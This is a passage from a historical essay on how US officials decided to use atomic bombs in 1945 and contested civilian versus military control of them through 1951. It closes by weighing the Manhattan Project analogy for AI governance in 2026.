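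LA-602 does not give a probability that the bomb would destroy the world, and its method could not produce one, because S is a ratio of energies. Popular accounts often say that the scientists put the chance at three in a million. Discover traces that figure to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who presented it as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. Later retellings presented the limit as the scientists' estimate. In 1945 it was still uncertain whether the physicists had overlooked something, and their calculation could not give the probability that they had.

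The physicists were right, but the same small group pointed out the danger, calculated it and accepted any remaining risk. There seems to be no record of anyone putting the question to Roosevelt or Truman. Bush's report of December 1942 mentions a "very slight" chance of destroying all life within a large area of unknown size, but this referred to the reactors that made plutonium. Bush used the danger to explain why the government should cover its contractors against legal claims. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised a similar fear about a planned underwater test. He warned that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

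### The Interim Committee and the scientists who objected

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Besides Stimson, it included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. Its official task, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and laws, but not whether to use the bomb.

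The committee nevertheless discussed how to use the bomb. Over lunch on 31 May, members considered demonstrating it to Japan on an empty site and decided against it, according to Atomic Archive. They worried that the bomb might be a dud, and that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area. They also thought a failed demonstration would waste the shock of a surprise attack. The members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the workers' families would be in the houses.

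Meanwhile, scientists at Arthur Compton's Chicago laboratory had begun to object. A committee under the physicist James Franck sent a report to Washington in June, and Szilard later organised a petition. The table shows what happened to these two documents and two others.

| Document | Main request | Who received it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 12 June | Show the bomb on a desert or a barren island instead of attacking without warning | Arthur Compton, who forwarded it with his doubts, and Stimson's aide George Harrison, who summarised it for Stimson on 26 June | None on the plan |
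| Scientific Panel's advice, 16 June | Use the bomb early, after telling the main allies about it | The Interim Committee | The committee confirmed its plan on 21 June |
| Bard's memo, 27 June | Give Japan a preliminary warning | Harrison, who sent it to Stimson | None; no warning named the bomb |
| Szilard's petition, 17 July | Publish detailed surrender terms before any use | Compton, Groves and, on 1 August, Stimson's office | None; Truman never saw it |

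Franck's committee argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that other countries needed to accept international control after the war, under which no single state would command the weapon. Without such control, it warned, a nuclear arms race would start by "the morning after our first demonstration". Szilard's petition, which about 68 of the project's scientists signed, raised the same fear but did not reject military use outright.

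The Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who all held senior posts in the project. Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. The panel could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, so it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The members also said they had no special competence to solve the political and military problems that atomic power raised. According to OSTI, the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June that the forces should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The committee therefore had scientific backing for a judgement mostly about how Japan's leaders would react, which the scientists had no special means of knowing.

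Nobody with the power to change the plan ever had to answer Franck or Szilard in person. The objectors might have lost even with a fair hearing, because many officials expected an invasion of Japan to cause many American deaths, and a demonstration of the bomb might well have failed.

Not all senior officers were keen on bombing cities. On 29 May Marshall warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow careless use of the bomb, and suggested hitting a purely military target first. The History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings about First Nuclear Use* calls Marshall the only high-level official whose doubts about atomic attacks on cities were recorded before Hiroshima. This slightly overstates the case, because Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he was uneasy about area bombing. Neither man pressed his concerns far enough to change the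 plan.

### Stimson and Kyoto

Stimson did insist on one change, which was to take Kyoto off the list of targets. Kyoto was Japan's former capital and had about a million inhabitants. In late May the group that Groves chaired to choose targets had named it as one of the best four, along with Kokura, Hiroshima and Niigata. Groves wanted it on the list, and said in an interview around 1963 that it "would have been the first city bombed". When Groves's side pressed for Kyoto again in July, Stimson took the matter to Truman, who was in Potsdam, Germany, to meet Churchill and Stalin.

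In his diary for 24 July, Stimson gave a strategic reason for sparing Kyoto. Destroying the city, he wrote, would cause so much bitterness that Japan might side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Groves later claimed to have supported Stimson, but in the same interview he described the episode at length as "interference".

Unlike Szilard, Stimson outranked Groves, had seen the list of targets, and could speak to the president directly. He also asked for a small change. Taking one city off the list did not delay the attack or reduce the number of bombs, and Nagasaki became the fourth target.

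The next day Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children. He wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". That was wrong. Hiroshima had an army headquarters, but it was also a city full of civilians. Bernstein and another historian, Richard Frank, think Truman either did not understand the weapon's power or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely misunderstood what he had approved and thought the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima was between a city and a military base.

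### From standing order to express authority

Air force commanders did not want to take responsibility for dropping the atomic bomb on cities on spoken instructions, so Groves drafted a written order. Marshall and Stimson approved it from Potsdam, and Gen. Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. Truman did not sign it. The order told the air force to drop the first bomb on one of the four cities when the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to use more bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff".

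Nobody therefore had to make a new decision before Nagasaki. Officers on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, brought the second attack forward from 11 to 9 August because they expected bad weather. Under Huntington's division of labour, officers could properly make this decision. But the date also determined how long Japan's leaders had to respond to Hiroshima, which was a political question, and they were still debating surrender when the second bomb fell. Wellerstein thinks Truman may not have realised that two bombs would follow so closely. Stimson had shown him a telegram with dates of about 6 and 24 August, but these covered only plutonium bombs, the type tested in New Mexico, and not the uranium bomb used on Hiroshima.

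On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop within about a week, sooner than planned. Marshall wrote at the bottom, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to Wallace's diary, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

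Until 10 August, commanders would go on dropping atomic bombs unless someone stopped them, but after that they had to wait for the president's order. Truman had still not ruled out another attack. The British telegram *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (National Security Archive, 2017) describes him as weighing a third bomb only hours before he received Japan's surrender. The rule that only the president could order an atomic attack stayed in force after the war, though officials soon began to argue over who should hold the weapons.

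### Did Truman decide?

Truman claimed the decision as his own. In notes for a speech in December 1945, he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam.

Historians disagree about how far that is true. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision by choosing between forms of diplomacy and war. He could, for example, have promised that Japan would keep its emperor, as the acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew, urged in June. Other historians, including Herbert Bix, doubt that such a promise would have brought surrender. Alperovitz also thinks the wish to impress the Soviet Union strongly influenced the choice, and Stimson did compare the bomb to a "royal straight flush" in dealings with Moscow.

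Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's administration, that US forces would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's part a "decision not to override previous plans". According to the summary in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and that his one major decision was a different one, which he did not fully understand. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, explains that Wellerstein's book follows how Truman's understanding of the bomb changed during his presidency.

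This dispute is partly about what counts as deciding. Truman had the power to stop the attack and several chances to do so, so he was responsible for letting it go ahead. But Burr's documents contain no record of a meeting at which Truman compared using the bomb with the alternatives. The order of 25 July also fits Norris's description better than Truman's own.

It is harder to establish whether Truman knew what he was letting happen. His order of 10 August supports Wellerstein's case, because a president who had knowingly approved the bombing of two cities would have had less reason to be shocked by dead children. But the order is not conclusive, because reports from Hiroshima could have made real to him what he already knew in the abstract. Japan's first offer to surrender also arrived that day, which gave him another reason to pause.

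Truman and his advisers discussed the invasion of Japan at the White House on 18 June. A record of what they said there about the bomb may be the most useful missing evidence, because the minutes mention only "certain other matters". John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, later recalled proposing that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor, then reveal the bomb if Tokyo still refused to surrender. He said Truman seemed interested but Byrnes blocked the idea. In another account, McCloy asked, "Why not use the bomb?"

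## The struggle over control of atomic weapons, 1945–1951

President Truman's order of 10 August 1945 barred commanders from dropping another atomic bomb without his permission. It did not settle who would own, build and store the bombs, or who would know how they worked. Over the next six years, American officials made four main decisions, about domestic law, an international authority, the storage of finished bombs, and the hydrogen bomb. Civilians made the final American choice each time, so the records of these decisions are a fair test of whether civilian control makes a government more restrained.

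### The first atomic law

The War Department began drafting a law on atomic energy before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Brig. Gen. Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a private attorney, worked on it with the Interim Committee, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. It would have given sweeping powers over research, materials and information to a part-time commission that could include serving military officers.

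According to Atomic Archive, Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence thought the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, found it unacceptable. They saw its emphasis on secrecy as a sign that the Army regarded the atom mainly as a weapon, according to Time.

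Szilard's petition had never reached Truman, but after the war the scientists could talk to senators and newspapers, and they were much more successful. According to the American Physical Society, scientists at the four main project sites agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, and Truman dropped the bill before the end of November.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945 that proposed a full-time civilian commission. Supporters of the armed forces kept pressing for a military role, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped them in early 1946. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board a say in the commission's business. After a public outcry he settled for a liaison committee with a right of appeal, and Truman signed McMahon's bill into law on 1 August 1946.

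The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up the following arrangement:

- The President appointed five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job.
- The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and every plant able to make a bomb's worth of it in a reasonable time. It also took over the Army's existing bombs.
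- The commission could make bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.
- The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee considered military. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the President.

Officers lost ownership of the bombs but kept a good deal of influence. The liaison committee could decide for itself which matters counted as military, and the head of the commission's weapons division had to be an officer.

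The number of bombs grew under the law. The Army had left the commission parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. The commissioners moved production from the laboratory to an assembly line, and after successful tests in 1948 they were able to double the stockpile. By 1950 they had almost 300 bombs. Royall, by then Secretary of the Army, told Truman in July 1948 that 98 per cent of spending on atomic energy went on weapons. Civilian ownership changed who could start an atomic attack, but the civilians also wanted a large arsenal.

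### Secrecy and public ownership until 1954

According to the State Department, Truman ordered officials on 15 August 1945 to release nothing about the bomb's design, production or military use without his specific approval. Congress made secrecy permanent with a new legal category, "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission had decided that publication was safe.

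This definition applied regardless of who had produced the information or whether an official had stamped it secret. A chemistry professor who worked out a new way to enrich uranium, without government money or access to government files, would have created restricted data. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The scientists who had campaigned against the secrecy of the May–Johnson bill therefore got the civilian commission they wanted, but also very strict secrecy.

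Business faced other limits. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material. Before licensing any industrial use of atomic energy, the commission had to report to the President on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress, which had 90 days to respond. Companies ran many of the plants and laboratories as contractors. General Electric, for example, could operate a large reactor for the government, but could not build its own and sell the electricity.

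It is hard to say how much this held industry back. Nuclear power was nowhere near profitable in these years, so private owners might have built very little even if the law had allowed it. The law hindered researchers more immediately, because no one could see restricted data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty".

The act also barred officials from sharing even industrial information with any other country, including allies, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Truman recalls in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, that Prime Minister Clement Attlee feared the bill would end this collaboration. The act did end it, and Britain began its own weapons programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. American secrecy gave Attlee's government another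 reason to build a bomb, though it might well have wanted one anyway.

Congress rewrote the law in 1954. According to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*, extreme secrecy protected much less after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, and the Republicans then in power favoured private ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors if they had a licence, although the government still owned the fuel.

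### The plan for international control

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked a group of consultants how the world might prevent an atomic arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. The consultants proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities to individual countries. Inspectors would then know that any national enrichment plant broke the rules, whatever its stated purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* claims that the plan would greatly reduce the danger of surprise attack once fully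 working, but warns that the transition would take a considerable time.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan.

| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
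|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | Much the same, with less insistence on owning mines | Countries keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage | It gives them up once the controls work | All countries destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | Certain punishment, which no great power can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

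Baruch thought a treaty that did not punish violations would be worthless. Acheson thought the punishment clause would add nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. Acheson had a good point, because a United Nations vote could not force a great power to submit, and countries willing to go to war with a great power over a violation would not need the vote.

Each side also wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until May 1948, when the commission reported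 that it saw no point in continuing them.

American officials blamed Moscow for the failure to agree on control of atomic weapons. In September 1948 the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* claimed that only the Soviet Union, Poland and Ukraine had blocked an agreement. This is a fair account of the votes, but officials wrote the paper during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, to justify keeping the bomb.

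A second explanation is that Baruch's changes ruined the plan. They surely made it less attractive to Stalin, but the UN commission reported that the Soviet Union had rejected even the controls that the majority considered technically essential, most of which came from Acheson and Lilienthal's version.

A third explanation, that no plan could have worked, fits the evidence best. Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Truman was pressing ahead too, and the US Navy and Army exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific in July 1946, in the first weeks of the talks. Even so, Stalin never received a more generous offer, so nobody can know how he would have answered one.

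Civilian control did not make the American offer more conciliatory, since it was a civilian who toughened it. Meanwhile Gen. Carl Spaatz, then about to become head of the Army's air forces, favoured international control and even world government.

### How few bombs there were

Baruch negotiated for the only country with atomic weapons, and almost nobody in Washington knew how few it had. Truman had been president for almost two years when the new commissioners gave him the figure, with their first report to him on 3 April 1947 (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972, *Atomic Shield*). The commissioners thought the number so secret that they left a blank for it in the report and told him in person.

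Lilienthal's *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes a White House meeting on 16 April at which Truman asked whether the supply of raw materials had improved.

Military planners also knew too little about the arsenal. In the summer of 1947 the air staff calculated that a war against the Soviet Union would require about 200 bombs, allowing for heavy losses of aircraft. At the end of that year the commission had 13. Secrecy hid the arsenal's weakness from the people who were relying on it, and probably made both Truman and the planners overconfident. It may also have hidden the weakness from Stalin, which would have been a benefit.

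### Truman refuses to hand over the bombs

Custody means physical possession of nuclear weapons, not the authority to order their use. The armed forces had wanted custody back since the 1947 handover, and they pressed harder after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. On 21 July, about a month into the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman for custody of the whole stockpile.

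Wellerstein (2025) sets out Forrestal's four arguments for giving the armed forces control of the bombs. Splitting control between two organisations could cause confusion and delay if an enemy attacked by surprise. Crews needed to handle a weapon regularly before they could trust it. The forces could store bombs closer to where they would need them. Experience with the bombs would also help scientists design better ones.

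Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, replied that the atomic bomb was not just another weapon, because it had wide diplomatic consequences. He also thought the commission could maintain and improve the bombs more efficiently if it kept them. Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), summarises both cases briefly and fairly. Lilienthal's own notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), show that he flattered Truman by saying the president had thought about these problems more than any other living man.

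Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. Truman answered that it "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Three years earlier he had written in his journal that the first target would be purely military.

Truman refused the request two days later. He said publicly that custody was a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948). He told Forrestal privately that the coming election had influenced him and that they could reconsider afterwards. He had also lost patience with the service chiefs, whom he had reprimanded in writing in May, and this contributed to his refusal. His budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that it would be terrible to give the bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

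Forrestal, Symington and Royall sided with the military in the dispute, although they were civilians. Their responsibility for winning a war if one came seems to have shaped their views more than their civilian status did.

Forrestal's argument about speed was weak in 1948. That spring the Air Force had only two teams able to assemble atomic bombs, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. Assembling 50 bombs, roughly the whole stockpile, would have taken them 25 to 38 days. A transfer lasting a few hours would have added little to that time. Forrestal himself said that the forces needed four months to prepare for custody.

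Of the four decisions, this one shows civilian restraint of the military most clearly. Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. While the commission held the bombs, an officer who wanted to disobey had no access to one, so the monitoring in Feaver's model was largely unnecessary.

### What NSC-30 settled

In May 1948, nearly three years after Hiroshima, officials still had no written rule on the use of atomic weapons. That month Royall asked the National Security Council, the President's committee on foreign and military policy, to decide whether the United States would use them in a war and who could order their use. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do so on their own initiative. Edmund Gullion, a State Department official, thought the authority should lie with the President, the Council and the Joint Chiefs together, according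 to *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, from The President and the Bomb.

The Council answered in September with a paper known as NSC-30. NSC-30 required the armed forces to plan for the possible use of atomic weapons and left the decision to use them to the President alone.

The paper deliberately recommended no decision on whether, when or in what circumstances the United States would use the bomb. It treated the choice of targets as mainly a military matter, though one that should also serve political aims. The Council thought that nobody could predict the next war well enough to decide in advance whether to use the bomb. It also feared that Soviet leaders might attack if they heard of any hesitation, and that a public debate would confront Americans with a moral question before they understood the danger.

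NSC-30 may have been the first document to give the President sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. The 1946 act does not mention use, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, although it is often cited as the legal basis for that authority. The act lets the President direct the commission to deliver weapons to the forces. In November 1950, after Truman had alarmed Attlee by refusing to rule out atomic attacks in Korea, the White House announced that, "by law", only the President could authorise the bomb's use. That overstated what Congress had written, although the President's powers as commander in chief supported much the same conclusion.

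Giving one person the decision to use atomic weapons does not guarantee that it will be made carefully. John Hickerson, a State Department official, warned that poor preparation might force a president to decide within a few hours, under great pressure. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, thought that public opinion might force an unwilling president to use the bomb, because Americans would not accept casualties that it could prevent. In September 1948 Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. According to the *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), officials were still working out in June 1952 how he should get advice before deciding.

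### How the armed forces gained custody anyway

A compromise was possible because each early bomb had a removable nuclear core and could not work as an atomic weapon without it. In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the Air Force store 89 bombs without cores in Britain. The commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out. This saved much of the time the forces wanted to save, but without the cores they still could not start an atomic war.

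On 6 April 1951 Truman authorised the transfer of nine complete bombs, the first to be transferred. He assigned them to Gen. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff and the senator's nephew, as his personal representative. Five days later he dismissed Gen. Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy. The timing suggests that Truman cared a great deal about which general would receive an order to use the bombs, though the records of the transfer do not prove it.

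Declassified figures show how the balance changed afterwards.

| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 |

Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, regarded the transfer of the nine bombs as the end of the commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. By 1961 the commission controlled less than 10 per cent of the stockpile, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*, which summarised the history for President Kennedy's national security adviser.

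Truman and Eisenhower approved one exception to civilian custody after another, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, though no president announced that the policy had been a mistake. The military's case had also grown stronger since 1948. By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, and the American forces had plenty of trained crews. The commission claimed that a presidential order would reach the storage sites in 12 minutes. The Pentagon replied that this estimate assumed ideal conditions, which were unlikely during an enemy attack.

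### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Americans had expected to have more time before the Soviet Union caught up.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 1945 | Stimson and Groves, briefing Truman | A Soviet bomb possible within four years, according to one account |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | An American lead of three to ten years in production plants |
| After the war | Groves | As long as 20 years |
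| July 1949 | Central Intelligence Agency | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific a few days later. Groves and others suspected that the reports were wrong, or that the Russians had merely had an accident.

Groves had some reason to expect that the Soviet Union would take a long time to build a bomb. He thought that it lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it, and he had worked hard to buy up the best ore elsewhere. But Soviet engineers obtained ore from Eastern Europe, Stalin gave them whatever labour and money they needed, and spies supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb. After years of guarding the secret, Groves was likely to overestimate its value, and compartmentalisation made it harder for anyone to correct him.

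The error affected policy. Baruch could insist on strict terms and wait, and Congress could accept the drawbacks of secrecy, if the American monopoly was going to last until the 1960s. It lasted only four years, so a weaker agreement in 1946 might have been worth more than it seemed. Because the Soviet test in 1949 surprised officials, they took up the next decision in a hurry.

### The hydrogen bomb

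The bombs used on Japan released energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists called the "Super", would set off one of those bombs to fuse light atoms such as deuterium, a form of hydrogen. According to a government paper printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and designers could increase its power indefinitely by adding more of the fuel, which was fairly cheap. Blast damage grows more slowly than energy, so 1,000 times the energy would flatten about 100 times the area, still enough to destroy any city on earth.

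The commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of civilian scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949. The eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, although they thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years. They recommended more and better fission bombs instead.

Some of their reasons were practical. Nobody had a workable design. The Super might also need tritium, another form of hydrogen, which the same reactors would have to make in place of plutonium. A reactor uses one neutron to make an atom of either, but a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, so each gram of tritium would mean making about 80 grams less plutonium.

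The members also objected on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, because its power to kill civilians had no limit. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their opposition depended more on what other countries did. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

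The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb, with Lilienthal in the majority. McMahon, who had written the law that put civilians in charge, urged Truman to build it. Several leading physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, did too.

The Joint Chiefs took a more moderate position than McMahon. They wanted scientists to find out whether the bomb was possible, but they did not ask for a crash programme. They argued mainly that the United States would be in an intolerable position if the Soviet Union had the weapon and it did not. They thought that the bomb would help to deter an attack, and that if the United States alone gave it up, friends and enemies would see this as weakness. They saw no sense in calling one weapon more immoral than another, because they considered war itself immoral.

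On deterrence, the advisers argued that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could reply with its large stock of fission bombs, which would also do terrible damage. That was probably true in 1949. But deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and the advisers could not show that Stalin would see the two arsenals as equal.

Few people took part in this argument, because nearly all the facts were restricted data. The public learned of it mainly by accident, when Senator Johnson mentioned the project on television on 1 November while complaining that scientists talked too much. Johnson had sponsored the May–Johnson bill, which included strict secrecy rules.

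Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal had signed the recommendation despite his doubts. The meeting reportedly lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said he had no choice. Truman (1950) made this major decision sound routine by telling the public, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control.

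Calculations in 1950 showed that the hydrogen bomb design officials had debated would probably fizzle. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design in early 1951. An American test in November 1952 released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weaker bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Under civilian control, the case for restraint got a proper hearing this time. The advisers were independent, and a majority of commissioners agreed with them. Their report reached Truman, who heard the argument and rejected it, as he was entitled to do. The military request was also milder than some civilians wanted.

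Truman does not seem to have seriously considered Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Unlike Baruch's plan, a ban on testing would have needed few inspectors on Soviet soil. No country could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and aircraft that had detected the small Soviet explosion of 1949 would probably have detected a much larger one. Stalin might still have cheated or refused. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and continued work on its own bomb.

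## How far the atomic comparison holds for AI

American officials often describe AI as a new Manhattan Project. According to MeriTalk, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026).

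That November, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect government data and supercomputers in one platform, and to work with companies and universities on at least 20 scientific problems. The order set no budget, according to Scientific American. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, or roughly $48 billion in 2011 dollars, by a calculation in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

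People have also called for Manhattan Projects on cancer and solar power. Somebody makes such a call almost every week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, so the phrase may mean little more than spending a lot of money quickly.

Some proposals take the atomic comparison more literally. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* suggests that the Army could again bring science and defence together, as it did when it built and guarded secret cities for the bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a full government takeover of AGI development, and warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project might be the most secure option but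 would concentrate power and frighten other countries. It proposes a US-led allied project instead.

### What a single case can support

The atomic bomb is a single case, so it is almost useless for estimating how often something happens. Suppose that expert warnings failed in the only case anyone had studied. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

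A single case can still refute a general claim. Scientists helped to defeat the May–Johnson bill in 1945, which disproves the claim that they never change weapons policy. A well-documented case can also show how one event caused another. Groves withheld figures, so planners could not check their assumptions and wrote plans for bombs that did not exist. The same thing is likely to happen again wherever the same conditions hold. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly advise readers to rely less on how the atomic story ended than on how leaders formed beliefs and reacted to information.

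People also choose historical cases that suit them. Tooze (2026) complains in *Against historic normalization* that those who turn to history in uncertain times usually find a comforting story, such as how governments managed the nuclear arms race. That story reflects survivorship bias, because nobody would cite the Cold War as a precedent if it had ended in nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She left out works with too little nuclear history or no recommendations for AI, so her sample favoured people who had found the comparison useful. Concepts and warnings also help officials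 think of possibilities but do not show how likely each one is.

### The two technologies side by side

| Feature | Atomic bombs, 1942–1951 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The US government, using contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Who owned it | The government, which from 1946 also owned the fissionable material | Companies and their shareholders; armed forces buy access |
| How many people could use it | Very few; in early 1948 the Air Force had two teams able to assemble a bomb | Anyone with an account; any Marine can get one for Maven |
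| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity, though anyone who holds a finished model can copy it |
| How visible a test or use is | Aircraft could detect a test from thousands of miles away | Public releases are obvious; private training and military use may leave no clear sign |
| Civilian value | Uncertain, with no profitable nuclear power | Already large |
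| How quickly it changes | Seven years from the first atomic test to the first hydrogen bomb test | New leading models every few months |

The largest difference may be who owns the technology. Zhang's *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* describes Washington as a customer waiting to buy technology it neither controls nor understands. That is a little harsh, since the Pentagon can punish a supplier in ways no ordinary customer can. But when Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon could not have trained Claude itself.

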